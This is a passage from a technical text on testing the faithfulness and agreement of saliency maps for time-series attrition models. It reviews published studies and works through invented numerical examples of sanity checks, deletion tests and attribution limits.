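### Right days, wrong behaviours

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) extended the artificial tests to 70 datasets by combining ten arrangements of the signal with seven kinds of background, such as pure noise, waves and series in which each value depends on the one before it. Each example had 50 features and 50 time steps. They trained LSTMs, LSTMs with input-cell attention, convolutional networks and transformers, and scored the inputs with ten methods, including gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion.

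They reported results only for models with an accuracy above 95%, so a model's failure to learn the signal could not explain a bad map. They measured precision, the share of highlighted importance that fell on signal cells, and recall, the share of the signal that the map highlighted. Both depended more on the type of model than on the scoring method. For LSTMs, removing the cells a map ranked highest lowered accuracy about as much as removing cells in random order.

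Most methods did better at finding the right time steps than the right features. Within an important time step, they highlighted nearly every feature, whether or not it carried the signal. On a map of attrition, a bright column for last week is therefore better evidence that the week mattered than that forum visits in that week did. A strip that shows only days, like the one Tan and colleagues drew, may lose less useful information than it appears to.

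The researchers leave the mechanism open. For LSTMs, the product of forget gates may be part of the explanation. All the behaviours recorded on one day enter the memory together and then pass through the same later gates, so large differences between days can hide the differences between behaviours. Forget gates can't be the full explanation, because convolutional networks for time series don't have them and had the same problem. An ordinary image network, which treated the whole table as a picture, separated the features much better.

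### Temporal saliency rescaling

To improve the maps, Ismail and colleagues proposed temporal saliency rescaling, which scores days and behaviours separately and can be added to any existing method:

1. Compute the ordinary map R(X) for the user's log X.
2. Set every behaviour on day t to zero, recompute the map, and add up the absolute changes in all its cells. The total is the day's time score. Repeat for every day.
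3. Discard the days whose time score is below a chosen threshold.
4. On each remaining day, set one behaviour to zero, recompute the map, and add up the changes again. The total is the feature score.
5. Multiply the time score by the feature score to get the final score for the cell.

If last week has a time score of 2, and the feature scores are 1.5 for cancellation-page visits and 0.2 for active days, the two cells for that week get scores of 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

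Step 4 of the published algorithm is ambiguous. Its wording sets the behaviour to zero on day t only, but its formula sets it to zero on every day. Under the formula, a behaviour's feature score is the same on every day, so all rows of the map have the same shape over time and differ only in scale. Such a map could not show that forum visits mattered a month ago and logins mattered last week.

In convolutional networks, rescaling raised a combined measure of precision and recall for gradient maps from 0.331 to 0.399 when the signal was in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when its position varied between examples. These are clear gains, but the maps still contained many errors.

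Silent days are a further problem in attrition models because they are already all zeros, so step 2 changes nothing and their time scores are exactly zero. Another problem is that the method measures changes in the map rather than in the prediction. In the small invented model, z = 1 − 0.5a + 2v, the slopes of the logit are the same for every log, so rescaling the gradient map would give zero everywhere, even for the visit that raises User A's risk.

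The amount of computation can also be large. A log with seven behaviours over 30 days requires up to 241 maps per user, or 66 if only five days pass the threshold. For 720 days, the maximum is 5,761.

### The present moment in intensive care

Saliency maps also highlight recent steps in models without forget gates, such as transformers. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) examined a small transformer that uses 231 measurements from intensive-care patients to predict, every five minutes, whether a patient's circulation will fail within the next 12 hours. They applied 14 scoring methods to the records of two patients. Methods based on gradients or SHAP highlighted the current time step and left the earlier ones almost blank.

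The maps also changed a lot between predictions only five minutes apart. At that rate, each patient has 2,016 predictions a week, each with its own map, and there is no agreed way to combine them. A company that recalculates every user's risk each day has the same problem.

Yadav and Subbian treat the blank past in these maps as a failure of the methods, but they did not test whether the model used earlier measurements. They computed the maps at moments when the patients' circulation had already failed, although the task is to predict failure before it happens. The definition of failure depends on blood pressure, lactate and certain drugs, so the model may have needed only the current measurements.

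They also found that some methods that hide or shuffle inputs gave scores to measurements taken after the prediction. This is more clearly a fault, because the model's design blocks all information from later steps, so these scores cannot describe that prediction. Analysts can easily check a map for this fault, since any cell that the model cannot use should be blank.

Yadav and Subbian recommend methods that learn a mask over the log. One of them, Dynamask, searches for a small set of cells that preserves the prediction when the rest are blurred, and it penalises abrupt changes over time. The resulting maps were smoother and grew brighter before the circulation failed. Their smoothness is not evidence of accuracy, because the penalty encourages it.

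### One score per cell

A sequence model combines days, so one day's behaviour can change what another day's behaviour means. A preprint from July 2026, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, makes the more general objection that ordinary attributions lose these relationships. Its explanation is inconsistent, since the abstract cites the way the methods compute their scores, while a later section cites the use of a single number per input.

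The experiments use three linear models with two time steps. In terms of attrition, let x₁ be a subscriber's listening in the first week and x₂ in the second:

- Model 1: βx₂
- Model 2: βx₂ + γx₁
- Model 3: βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁), for data in which x₂ always equals δx₁

For every real subscriber, the last term of Model 3 is zero, so it makes the same predictions as Model 1. The gradient method scored the first week 0, 0.50 and 0.25 in Models 1, 2 and 3. The first two scores are right, but the third reflects logs that no subscriber could produce. The error therefore comes from how the method handles impossible inputs, not from having one score per cell.

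The preprint also states, wrongly, that every version of SHAP will credit the first week in Model 1 whenever the two weeks are correlated. Only the version that fills in missing values with ones that fit the known values does this, and in the preprint's own test KernelSHAP gave the first week a credit of 0.00.

None of the three models contains an interaction, so they can't be used to test whether a map can show that one day's activity changes the meaning of another's. A separate invented example, with two new models, can be used for this. Let v be 1 if a user visited the cancellation page last week, and s be 1 if the user switched plans the week before that. In the first new model, a visit is a warning sign unless the user has just switched plans. In the second, the effects of the visit and the switch are added together.

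| Logit | Neither | Visit only | Switch only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction: −1 + 2v(1 − s) | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| No interaction: −1 + v − s | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

For a user who visited the page and switched plans, with a user who did neither as the baseline, the Shapley values in both models are +1 for the visit and −1 for the switch. The maps are identical, although switching plans without visiting the page lowers the risk only in the second model. The general objection that one score per cell can't always show how days combine is therefore correct.

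An additional calculation can distinguish the models:

z(both) − z(visit only) − z(switch only) + z(neither).

It gives −2 for the first model and 0 for the second. Testing one pair takes only four runs of the model, but a log with 210 cells has 21,945 pairs, so an analyst would have to choose which pairs to test.

The preprint instead proposes a larger table, with a score for each combination of input, time step and predicted variable. This could help with models that forecast many variables. But a typical attrition model has one output, so the table would still have only one score for each input and time step, and it would not distinguish the two models above.

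### Newer sequence models

State-space models, a newer alternative to transformers, update a memory at each step much as LSTMs do. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved that in a large family of these models the slope for an earlier input shrinks exponentially with its distance from the current step. They found this decay in Mamba, a well-known example, even before training, so it must come from the model's design rather than from data.

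The researchers then trained several models to classify images presented as sequences of 1,024 pixels, and added noise to the first or last 32. Noise in the last pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 0.674 to 0.126, while noise in the first pixels cut it only to 0.658. The transformer was affected more by noise at the beginning, which cut its accuracy from 0.580 to 0.447, than by noise at the end, which cut it to 0.535. The edges of a photograph are unlikely to differ that much in usefulness. A map of Mamba that highlights the last pixels would therefore correctly show what the model relies on, but would be a poor guide to which parts of the image contain useful information.

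However, decaying slopes do not fully explain what a model remembers. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) reports that these models remembered the first items of a sequence best, which the theory of exponential decay does not predict.

Transformers have no single built-in tendency. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that blocking information from later positions, a common design, pushes deep transformers towards early positions. Some ways of encoding position pull each layer back towards nearby ones. *Recency Biased Causal Attention for Time-series Forecasting* (Hegazy, Mahoney and Erichson, 2025) reports that standard attention has no built-in preference for recent steps and that adding one consistently improved the models tested, apparently because focusing on the recent past often helps in forecasting real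 series.

A preference for recent positions can be very stable in language models. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured the importance of each position in ten-word windows for four transformers. The profiles for ordinary and scrambled texts were almost identical, with correlations above 0.99. In the early layers, the last two positions received 30% to 40% of the importance, compared with 20% if all positions counted equally. In the final layer, the last position received nearly all of it, which is unavoidable because these models compute the next word from that position alone.

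Scrambling the test texts shows that the profile does not depend on the particular text being tested. But the models may have learned the profile from ordinary text, in which recent words usually matter most, rather than getting it from their architecture. A preference learned from real users would also remain if an analyst scrambled the logs after training.

Transformers can also identify earlier steps correctly. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) trained transformers on simulated series in which they knew which past values affected each variable. Scores computed backwards through the network recovered those values and their delays at least as well as specialised methods did. Most of the simulations had no hidden common causes, but user logs usually have them.

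The closest evidence to attrition comes from Pandey and colleagues' tests on logs of video viewing and film ratings. For a convolutional network, integrated gradients gave a flat profile over time on the video data and a sharp spike at the end on the film data. This network averages its outputs over all time steps, so no product of gates reduces the influence of early ones. Because the same design gave both profiles, it cannot explain the spike alone. The task is a more likely explanation, since the film model predicted the next film and the video model predicted whether someone would keep watching. The comparison did not include an LSTM, so it is not evidence that a bright final week on an LSTM's map is real.

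### Separating real recency from an artefact

The most direct way to find out what early days reveal about users is to train a model without the late ones. Kwon and colleagues' model performed worse without the last week but still predicted fairly well, although differences in log length may have helped. If a model trained only on early days predicts well, a map that leaves those days black does not show that they are uninformative, because the full model may find the same information in later days.

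Reversing the logs and retraining the model helps to show whether the map favours recent days because of the users' behaviour or the architecture. The final week then enters the model first. If the bright cells move with it to the start, the users' behaviour is the likely cause. If the end of the sequence stays bright, although it now holds the oldest days, the model or the saliency method is responsible. Analysts can also shuffle the days of each log at random before training. No position is then more informative than another on average, so any remaining slope in brightness across the overall map is an artefact.

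Neither test shows whether the method would reveal an early signal that the model uses. An analyst can check this by planting such a signal in the data. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) applies this principle to forecasting models. Its benchmark uses artificial data with known drivers and compares explanations with those drivers, without altering any inputs.

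For attrition, an analyst can plant a signal in real logs. The analyst gives each log a new random label, adds three forum visits on day 5 to every log labelled 1, and trains the usual model. Only the planted visits can predict the new labels, so accuracy above 50% on fresh logs must come from them.

| Accuracy on fresh logs | Day 5 on the map | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% | Dark | The model has not learned the early signal, so the map may be right |
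| High | Dark | The model uses the signal, but the method misses it |
| High | Bright | The model and the method can both handle an early signal of this kind |

Planting the same visits on day 25 shows how much brightness depends on position alone. The analyst should also try weaker signals, because a model may retain information about three extra visits but lose it for a slight decline. Some planted signals should be gaps in activity, because a zero baseline assigns no importance to days without activity, and a test with only extra visits would miss this.

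## Faithfulness: testing whether a map reflects the model

A map is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on. Planting a signal in the data gives an analyst a correct answer to compare the map with, but only for a model trained on the altered data. Nobody knows the correct map for a model that a company already uses, so researchers test its map indirectly, by altering the model or the log and checking how the map or the prediction changes.

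Faithfulness is different from plausibility, which is how well a map fits an expert's expectations. Sarpong and Commey contrast what the model does with what a person would do given the same input. In the 2019 study of maintenance visits, company experts made a surprising map plausible by suggesting why a single unscheduled visit might please a customer, but this was not evidence of how the LSTM made its predictions. A faithful map can also look implausible. If the health-app model partly identified leavers by the length of their logs, a faithful map might have made no sense to a coach, but it could have exposed a fault in the data.

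Sarpong and Commey point out that methods designed to be complete trivially pass a test of completeness, which some researchers treat as a measure of faithfulness. The maps these methods produce can still divide the total among the wrong cells.

### Randomising the model

A map that stays the same when the model changes can't explain the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to design two tests for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the parameter test, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. In the data test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

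Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. The maps from both failed methods hardly changed in the parameter test, however much of the network was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a model.

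With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so the input image remains visible in the map whatever the gradients are.

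This matters even more for activity logs, which are mostly zeros. Suppose 30 of a log's 210 cells contain activity. Gradient times input scores the other 180 cells zero under every model, so the rank correlation between two models' absolute maps will be about 0.99 even if their slopes are unrelated. An analyst should therefore keep the signs or compare only the 30 active cells.

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) recommends computing the map with and without the multiplier. For images, only the version of integrated gradients without it changed clearly when the model's weights were randomized. For a text classifier, both versions changed. The researchers think this is because they summed the scores across the numbers that represent each word, which largely cancelled the input's own pattern. Models that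 read lists of events may behave more like the text classifier, and models that read tables of counts more like the image classifier, though these studies tested neither.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so even a random network's output may depend mostly on it. The correct maps for the trained and random networks could then look alike, and their similarity would not be evidence against the mapping method.

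Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks that avoid this problem. In one, each picture combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the randomisation test, done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. They compared example maps by eye, but this is enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to training.

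Attrition models have a similar difficulty. An untrained LSTM with forget gates near 0.5 keeps about a thousandth of its memory after ten days, so its map is bright only at the end. If recent activity is the best predictor, a faithful map of the trained LSTM will also be bright at the end, so similarity between the two maps doesn't show whether the trained model's map is faithful. The analyst can follow Yona and Greenfeld and train the model on a task whose answer lies earlier in the sequence, such as detecting extra forum visits planted on day 5.

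Passing proves little on its own. Random noise, drawn afresh for each model, would pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests.

### Deleting the highlighted cells

Deletion tests come closer to measuring what a model relies on. The analyst replaces the cells that the map ranks highest, reruns the model and measures how far its accuracy falls, or how far the probability of the predicted class falls for each user. A related test keeps only the highest-ranked cells and replaces the rest. The fall in the first test is usually called comprehensiveness, and the fall in the second is called sufficiency (Sarpong and Commey).

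Deleting an input and keeping only that input can give conflicting results. If a model's prediction depends only on whether the user opened the cancellation page at all, then for the user who opened it in each of the last two weeks, deleting one visit changes nothing, but keeping only that visit preserves the full effect of both.

Deleting almost anything may harm a prediction, so the test needs a comparison. One common measure, the degradation score, compares deletion in the map's order with deletion in the reverse order:

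DS = (1/m) Σ_i [ p_i(lowest-ranked first) − p_i(highest-ranked first) ].

Here p_i is the probability of the originally predicted class after i deletions, and m is the number of deletions. A score near zero means the map's order made no difference, and a negative score means the cells it ranked lowest mattered more.

Another useful test compares deleting inputs in the map's order with deleting them in random order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) does this for 30 sales series drawn at random from about 175,000. On average, deletion in the map's order did more damage than random deletion (p < 0.001), but the gap's standard deviation across series was about as large as its mean. If the gaps were normally distributed, the map would do no better than a random order for roughly one series in six. A method can therefore pass this test on average across a user base and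 still produce a useless map for an individual user whom a retention team plans to call.

The replacement value also affects the result. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with this value. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) therefore specifies three replacement rules for its deletion tests, with random and reversed orders as controls.

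### Retraining after deletion

Like occlusion, deletion tests run the model on unfamiliar logs, which can itself cause errors. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their network classified 76.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information was still in the photographs, but the original network had not been trained on such images.

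Researchers proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each mapping method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels, trained five new networks from scratch and measured their average accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the better the method scores. They checked the test on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, using the worst possible ranking, which removed those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even while only useless features were being removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features had gone.

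Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking on photographs, and usually did worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not beat the random ranking either. Two SmoothGrad variants, one that averages the squares of the noisy gradients and one that uses their variance, did far better.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the map was meant to explain, but they argue that a large fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original used the deleted inputs. *GANMEX* (2020) treats the result more as an indicator of the dataset's key features. That interpretation fits attrition data better, because many columns contain overlapping information. Suppose that a KKBox model uses seconds of listening but not the number of songs. A faithful map highlights the seconds. After the analyst deletes them, a new model can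 learn nearly the same thing from the number of songs, so accuracy barely falls and the faithful map scores poorly.

An unfaithful map can also get a good score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves this with two features, only one of which predicts the outcome. In an attrition example, suppose that logins predict leaving and changes of profile picture do not. One model uses logins, and another, badly trained, uses picture changes. Faithful maps highlight logins for the first model and picture changes for the second. A map that always highlights logins contains no information about either model, but it scores better on average than the faithful maps because deleting logins always removes the useful data.

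Song and colleagues found a related weakness when they blurred existing maps without using the model. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet the blurred maps scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons. The shape of the deleted area seems to explain much of this. On photographs of birds, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy with a random half of the pixels deleted, but 28% with one random rectangle of the same size deleted. Scattered gaps are easier to fill in from neighbouring pixels than a large hole. The squared and variance versions of SmoothGrad tended to remove whole objects in Hooker and colleagues' test, so their advantage may come partly from the shape of their maps.

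Deleting a block of days would probably also reduce accuracy more than deleting the same number of scattered days, since one Tuesday's listening often resembles the next. If a map highlights the whole last fortnight, deleting it should therefore reduce accuracy more than deleting a random fortnight, as well as more than deleting random cells. If the map highlights different days for leavers and stayers, the new model can tell the two groups apart by the positions of the gaps alone, so accuracy stays high even though the deleted values mattered.

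### Leavers, stayers and the value zero

Average deletion scores can conceal a large difference between the predicted classes. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, tested five mapping methods with two kinds of network on four standard collections of time series. They adjusted the degradation score by subtracting half the gap between the classes:

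DS_c = DS − ½ |DS₁ − DS₀|.

On one two-class dataset, occlusion's average score with values replaced by zeros fell from 0.205 to −0.001 after the adjustment. The researchers had sampled the classes equally, so almost all of the effect must have come from one class. On another dataset, replacing values in series from one class had little effect with any of the six replacement methods.

Baer and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to associate some replacement values with a particular class. Replacing an important value with zero could then strengthen the prediction that the replacement was supposed to weaken. They did not isolate this mechanism, but we should expect it in attrition models, where zero represents inactivity, which is itself a sign of leaving.

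The test can go badly wrong, as it does with the small invented model z = 1 − 0.5a + 2v. Neither user below has visited the cancellation page, so only the seven days of last week affect z. A faithful map highlights the leaver's six inactive days and the stayer's six active days.

| User | Probability of the predicted class | After making the highlighted days silent | After making the highlighted days active |
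|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted leaver, 1 active day | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Predicted stayer, 6 active days | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

Replacing days with zeros makes the map appear useless for the user the model expects to leave and excellent for the user it expects to stay, although the map is equally faithful for both. Replacing them with active days reverses the result. An average over both groups would mostly reflect how many users the model expects to stay. A better test replaces each user's days with the same stretch of days from a similar user who has the opposite prediction.

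Different scores for the two classes do not always mean that the deletion test is at fault. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, added simple patterns to random noise, with a stronger or longer pattern in one class. Because they knew where the patterns were, they could also score each map by how well it located them. The maps located patterns better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of eight datasets, but scored better on deletion for the other class in six of eight. The correlation between the two scores for individual series ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

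These results show that deletion is a poor substitute for knowing where the signal is. The location score is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. As the researchers acknowledge, a network may recognise a sudden rise from its edge alone, and a faithful map would then leave most of the pattern unhighlighted.

### What complete attributions cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone who sees only an attribution can infer how the model responds when one feature changes near the user's actual value. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients.

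Let f be the model, x the user's log and μ the baseline, which may be one log or a distribution of many. A method that gives feature j the score φ_j is complete if

Σ_j φ_j(f, μ, x) = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ.

A feature-importance method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f(x) = Σ_j f_j(x_j), it gives feature j the same score as it would if the model were f_j alone.

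Let g be any behaviour of the model when feature j lies within a distance δ of the user's value, whether rising, falling or flat, and let c be any number. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some model in a sufficiently rich class behaves exactly like g in that neighbourhood and still has φ_j = c.

A single feature is enough to illustrate the proof. Suppose a subscriber listened for 5 hours last week and the baseline is 0 hours. With only one feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal z(5) − z(0). The table gives the logits of three invented models, which are linear between the points shown.

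| Model | 0 hours | 4 hours | 5 hours | 6 hours | Attribution | Slope at 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 0 | −0.8 | −1 | −1.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Fall, then rise | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Fall, then flat | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

All three maps show a score of −1 in the same cell. More listening would lower this subscriber's predicted risk only in the model with the steady fall, but a team might draw that conclusion from any of the maps. The attribution depends on the model's behaviour across the whole range from 0 to 5 hours, so models with different curves over that range can produce the same score.

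Therefore, no rule based only on such attributions can reliably distinguish models whose output rises near the user from models whose output falls. If a rule is guaranteed to recognise every rising model with a probability of at least 0.8, the highest probability it can guarantee for recognising falling models is 0.2. In general, specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, which is the trade-off that guessing achieves.

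The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the user's value and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the user with straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size are rich enough. Linear models are not, and the usual methods recover their behaviour correctly. The proof treats features as continuous, though Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to features with more than a few separate values. The theorem does not cover yes-or-no features such as automatic renewal, because they have no values near the current one.

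The guarantee concerns the worst model in the class, which training may rarely produce. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether attributions could predict the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images. None of the datasets contained user logs, so the size of the problem for attrition models is unknown.

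Another of their results is meant to show that failures are common even among simple models, but it needs a stronger condition than the one they give. For curves of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they state that the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the curves whenever the baseline average of xⁿ lies between ½ and 1. With n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.8, which meets this condition, the sign is wrong for only about 2% of the curves. The claim does hold if the baseline values also average zero, but a baseline close to the user can make the sign of an attribution much more reliable.

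The attributions can also still be correct as contributions, despite the theorem. In the table of listening hours, under all three models, −1 is the correct difference from a subscriber who listened for 0 hours. The mistake is to read a contribution as a sensitivity. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients for sufficiently small changes, because gradients measure sensitivity to such changes, but they can fail for larger ones.

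Another way to avoid the theorem is to drop the two requirements. *Prospector Heads* (2024) presents a method that is deliberately neither complete nor linear, partly because of this theorem. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues more generally that the usual requirements are limiting and lead to similar attributions. Researchers still have to show that the maps from a method that avoids the theorem are faithful. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on the stability of feature rankings across equally good models when features are correlated.

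Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by running it on changed inputs. An analyst can check whether more listening would lower the subscriber's logit by running the model with 5.5, 6 and 7 hours. For a count of active days in a week, eight runs cover every possible value. Testing combinations of features takes many more runs. The researchers calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changes of 5% in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, with a detection rate above 90% and no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too steeply.

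### A test sequence for an attrition model

An analyst could test a map of an attrition model in the following order.

1. Write down the question that the map should answer, including the output, the baseline and the size of change that matters. If the question concerns only a few cells, query the model about them and skip the map.
2. Replace the trained weights with random ones and recompute the maps for a few hundred users. Then retrain the model on shuffled labels and do the same. Compare the maps with their signs, using only cells that contain activity. If they barely change, plant a signal away from the end of the log to find out whether the method or the shared preference for recent days is responsible.
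3. On about 1,000 users held out from training, replace the top 5%, 10% and 20% of cells. For a log of 210 cells, that means about 10, 21 and 42. Take the new values from similar users with the opposite prediction, and repeat the test with a second replacement rule.
4. Delete the same number of cells in orders that do not depend on the model: at random, in random blocks of days, from the most recent day backwards, and from the busiest cell down. The last two do the job that the edge detector does for photographs. If deleting the most recent days does as much damage as following the map, the map has identified little that a calendar could not.
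5. Calculate the gap between the map and each of these orders for every user. Report the average and the spread separately for predicted leavers and predicted stayers.
6. Retrain after deletion only to learn whether the deleted cells held information that the rest of the log lacks. Train several models for each order, because accuracy varies between runs.
7. Before anyone acts on a bright cell in one user's map, change that cell to a few realistic values, adjust any columns that must change with it, and run the original model again.

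## Agreement: whether another method or training run gives the same map

A faithful map describes one model, scored by one method, for particular users. Changing any of these can change the map. A second method may measure a different quantity. Retraining can produce an equally accurate model that uses different columns to reach the same predictions. Two users with almost the same log can get different maps if the slope of the model's function changes between them.

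Random variation within a method can look like disagreement between methods or training runs. KernelSHAP, for example, runs the model on a random sample of altered logs, so it can give the same user's features different scores each time. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) measures this variation by explaining one input several times, adding up the absolute differences between the first set of scores and each later set, and averaging the totals. Comparing two methods or two models is informative only when this average is small.

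### Five methods on the same courses

Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, compared methods on activity logs from five online courses. For each course, they trained a bidirectional LSTM on 42 measures of weekly activity to predict whether a student would pass. They had removed students whose first two weeks of assignments made failure almost certain, so the task resembles predicting attrition without the easiest cases. They explained the predictions for 100 students per course, half of whom had passed.

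One of the five methods was LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It replaces the model, near one user, with a simpler model that people can read:

1. Make many copies of the user's log with slightly different values.
2. Run the original model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closer to the user's real log.
4. Fit a simple model, such as a linear regression, to the original model's outputs.
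5. Use the coefficients of the simple model as the scores.

With squared errors, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ_k π_k · [f(x_k) − g(x_k)]² + Ω(g).

Here f is the original model, x_k is the k-th copy, π_k is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients resemble slopes, but they describe a whole neighbourhood of the user's log, and the analyst chooses the size of that neighbourhood.

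KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP both estimate Shapley values, while DiCE and CEM search for altered logs. DiCE finds the smallest changes that would reverse the prediction. The study's version of CEM finds what must stay absent from the log for the prediction to hold. Swamy and colleagues converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1, discarding the signs of the LIME and SHAP scores.

LIME highlighted a few measures in the second half of a digital signal processing course and nothing in the first weeks, while CEM highlighted some behaviour from week 1. The two SHAP methods gave nearly identical maps, and DiCE's was fairly close to them. When the researchers plotted the scores for all five courses together, the points clustered by method rather than by course. They concluded that the choice of method influences the scores much more than the model or the data.

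That conclusion needs some care. The five models used the same measures of student behaviour, so their maps may have been similar because students pass these courses in similar ways. Some of the distance between methods also comes from their settings. Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023) note in *Trusting the Explainers* that LIME's software keeps at most ten features by default. The signal-processing log has 420 cells, so a map with ten coloured cells will look unlike a SHAP map whatever the model. Still, a course team would have concluded that the first weeks didn't matter if it had seen only the LIME map, but not if it had seen the CEM map.

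Swamy and colleagues also tried to determine which method was right. The instructor of the signal-processing course supplied a chart of which weeks build on which, and they trained new models to predict performance on a single week's assignment. Week 5 builds on weeks 3 and 4, and LIME, PermutationSHAP and CEM all gave some importance to week 4. Week 9 builds on weeks 5 and 6, but LIME mostly highlighted week 9 itself. This comparison can't show which method is right, because the chart describes what students need to know, whereas a map should describe what the model uses. A model might predict the week 9 result well from week 9 activity, in which case LIME's map would be correct.

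### Whether different methods should agree

Methods that answer different questions need not agree. The small invented model, z = 1 − 0.5a + 2v, gives user A, who has no active days and one visit to the cancellation page, a predicted probability of 0.95. The model is linear and we know exactly how it works, but which input matters more still depends on the question.

| Question about User A | Active days | Cancellation-page visits | Brighter cell |
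|---|---|---|---|
| How steep is the logit? | 0.5 per day | 2 per visit | Visits |
| How much does the input contribute, compared with a user who has 4 active days and no visits? | +2 | +2 | Neither |
| How much does it contribute, compared with a user who has 7 active days and no visits? | +3.5 | +2 | Active days |
| Could changing this input alone bring the probability below 0.5? | Yes, 7 active days would give 0.38 | No, removing the visit would leave 0.73 | Active days |

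All four rows are correct. An analyst who took a vote among them would get a number that answers none of the questions.

Disagreement is more informative when two methods estimate the same quantity. KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP should agree if they explain the same output with the same background data, and if they don't, at least one estimate is poor. Their close match in the course data is a check on the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that Shapley values were the right quantity to compute. Methods can also share a fault. For example, gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline will all assign zero effect to a silent fortnight, even if the silence affected the prediction.

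People often compare methods without first deciding what they want to know. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compares six methods on four datasets and eight models and finds that the methods often disagree. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% said they ran into such disagreements in their daily work, and the study found no principled approach that they used to resolve them.

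*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that no single correct explanation of a prediction exists, so someone who supplies both the model and the explanation can choose one that nobody else can contest. A vendor of attrition software could abuse this freedom by trying several methods and showing the client the map that best supports the campaign it wants to sell. A simple protection is to choose the question and the method before looking at any maps.

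*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting analysts control during training how much explanation methods disagree about the model. This may produce models that are easier to explain, but agreement that was trained into a model is no longer independent evidence that either map is right.

### Equally accurate models

Even with one method and one question, retraining can change the map. Suppose a music service records the number of songs played and the seconds of listening, and the analyst standardises both columns, so that 0 is the average and −2 is two standard deviations below it. The columns are almost identical because most songs have similar lengths. A linear model can therefore split the weight between them in many ways while barely changing its predictions. The table shows each column's contribution to the prediction for a subscriber at −2 on both, compared with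 an average subscriber.

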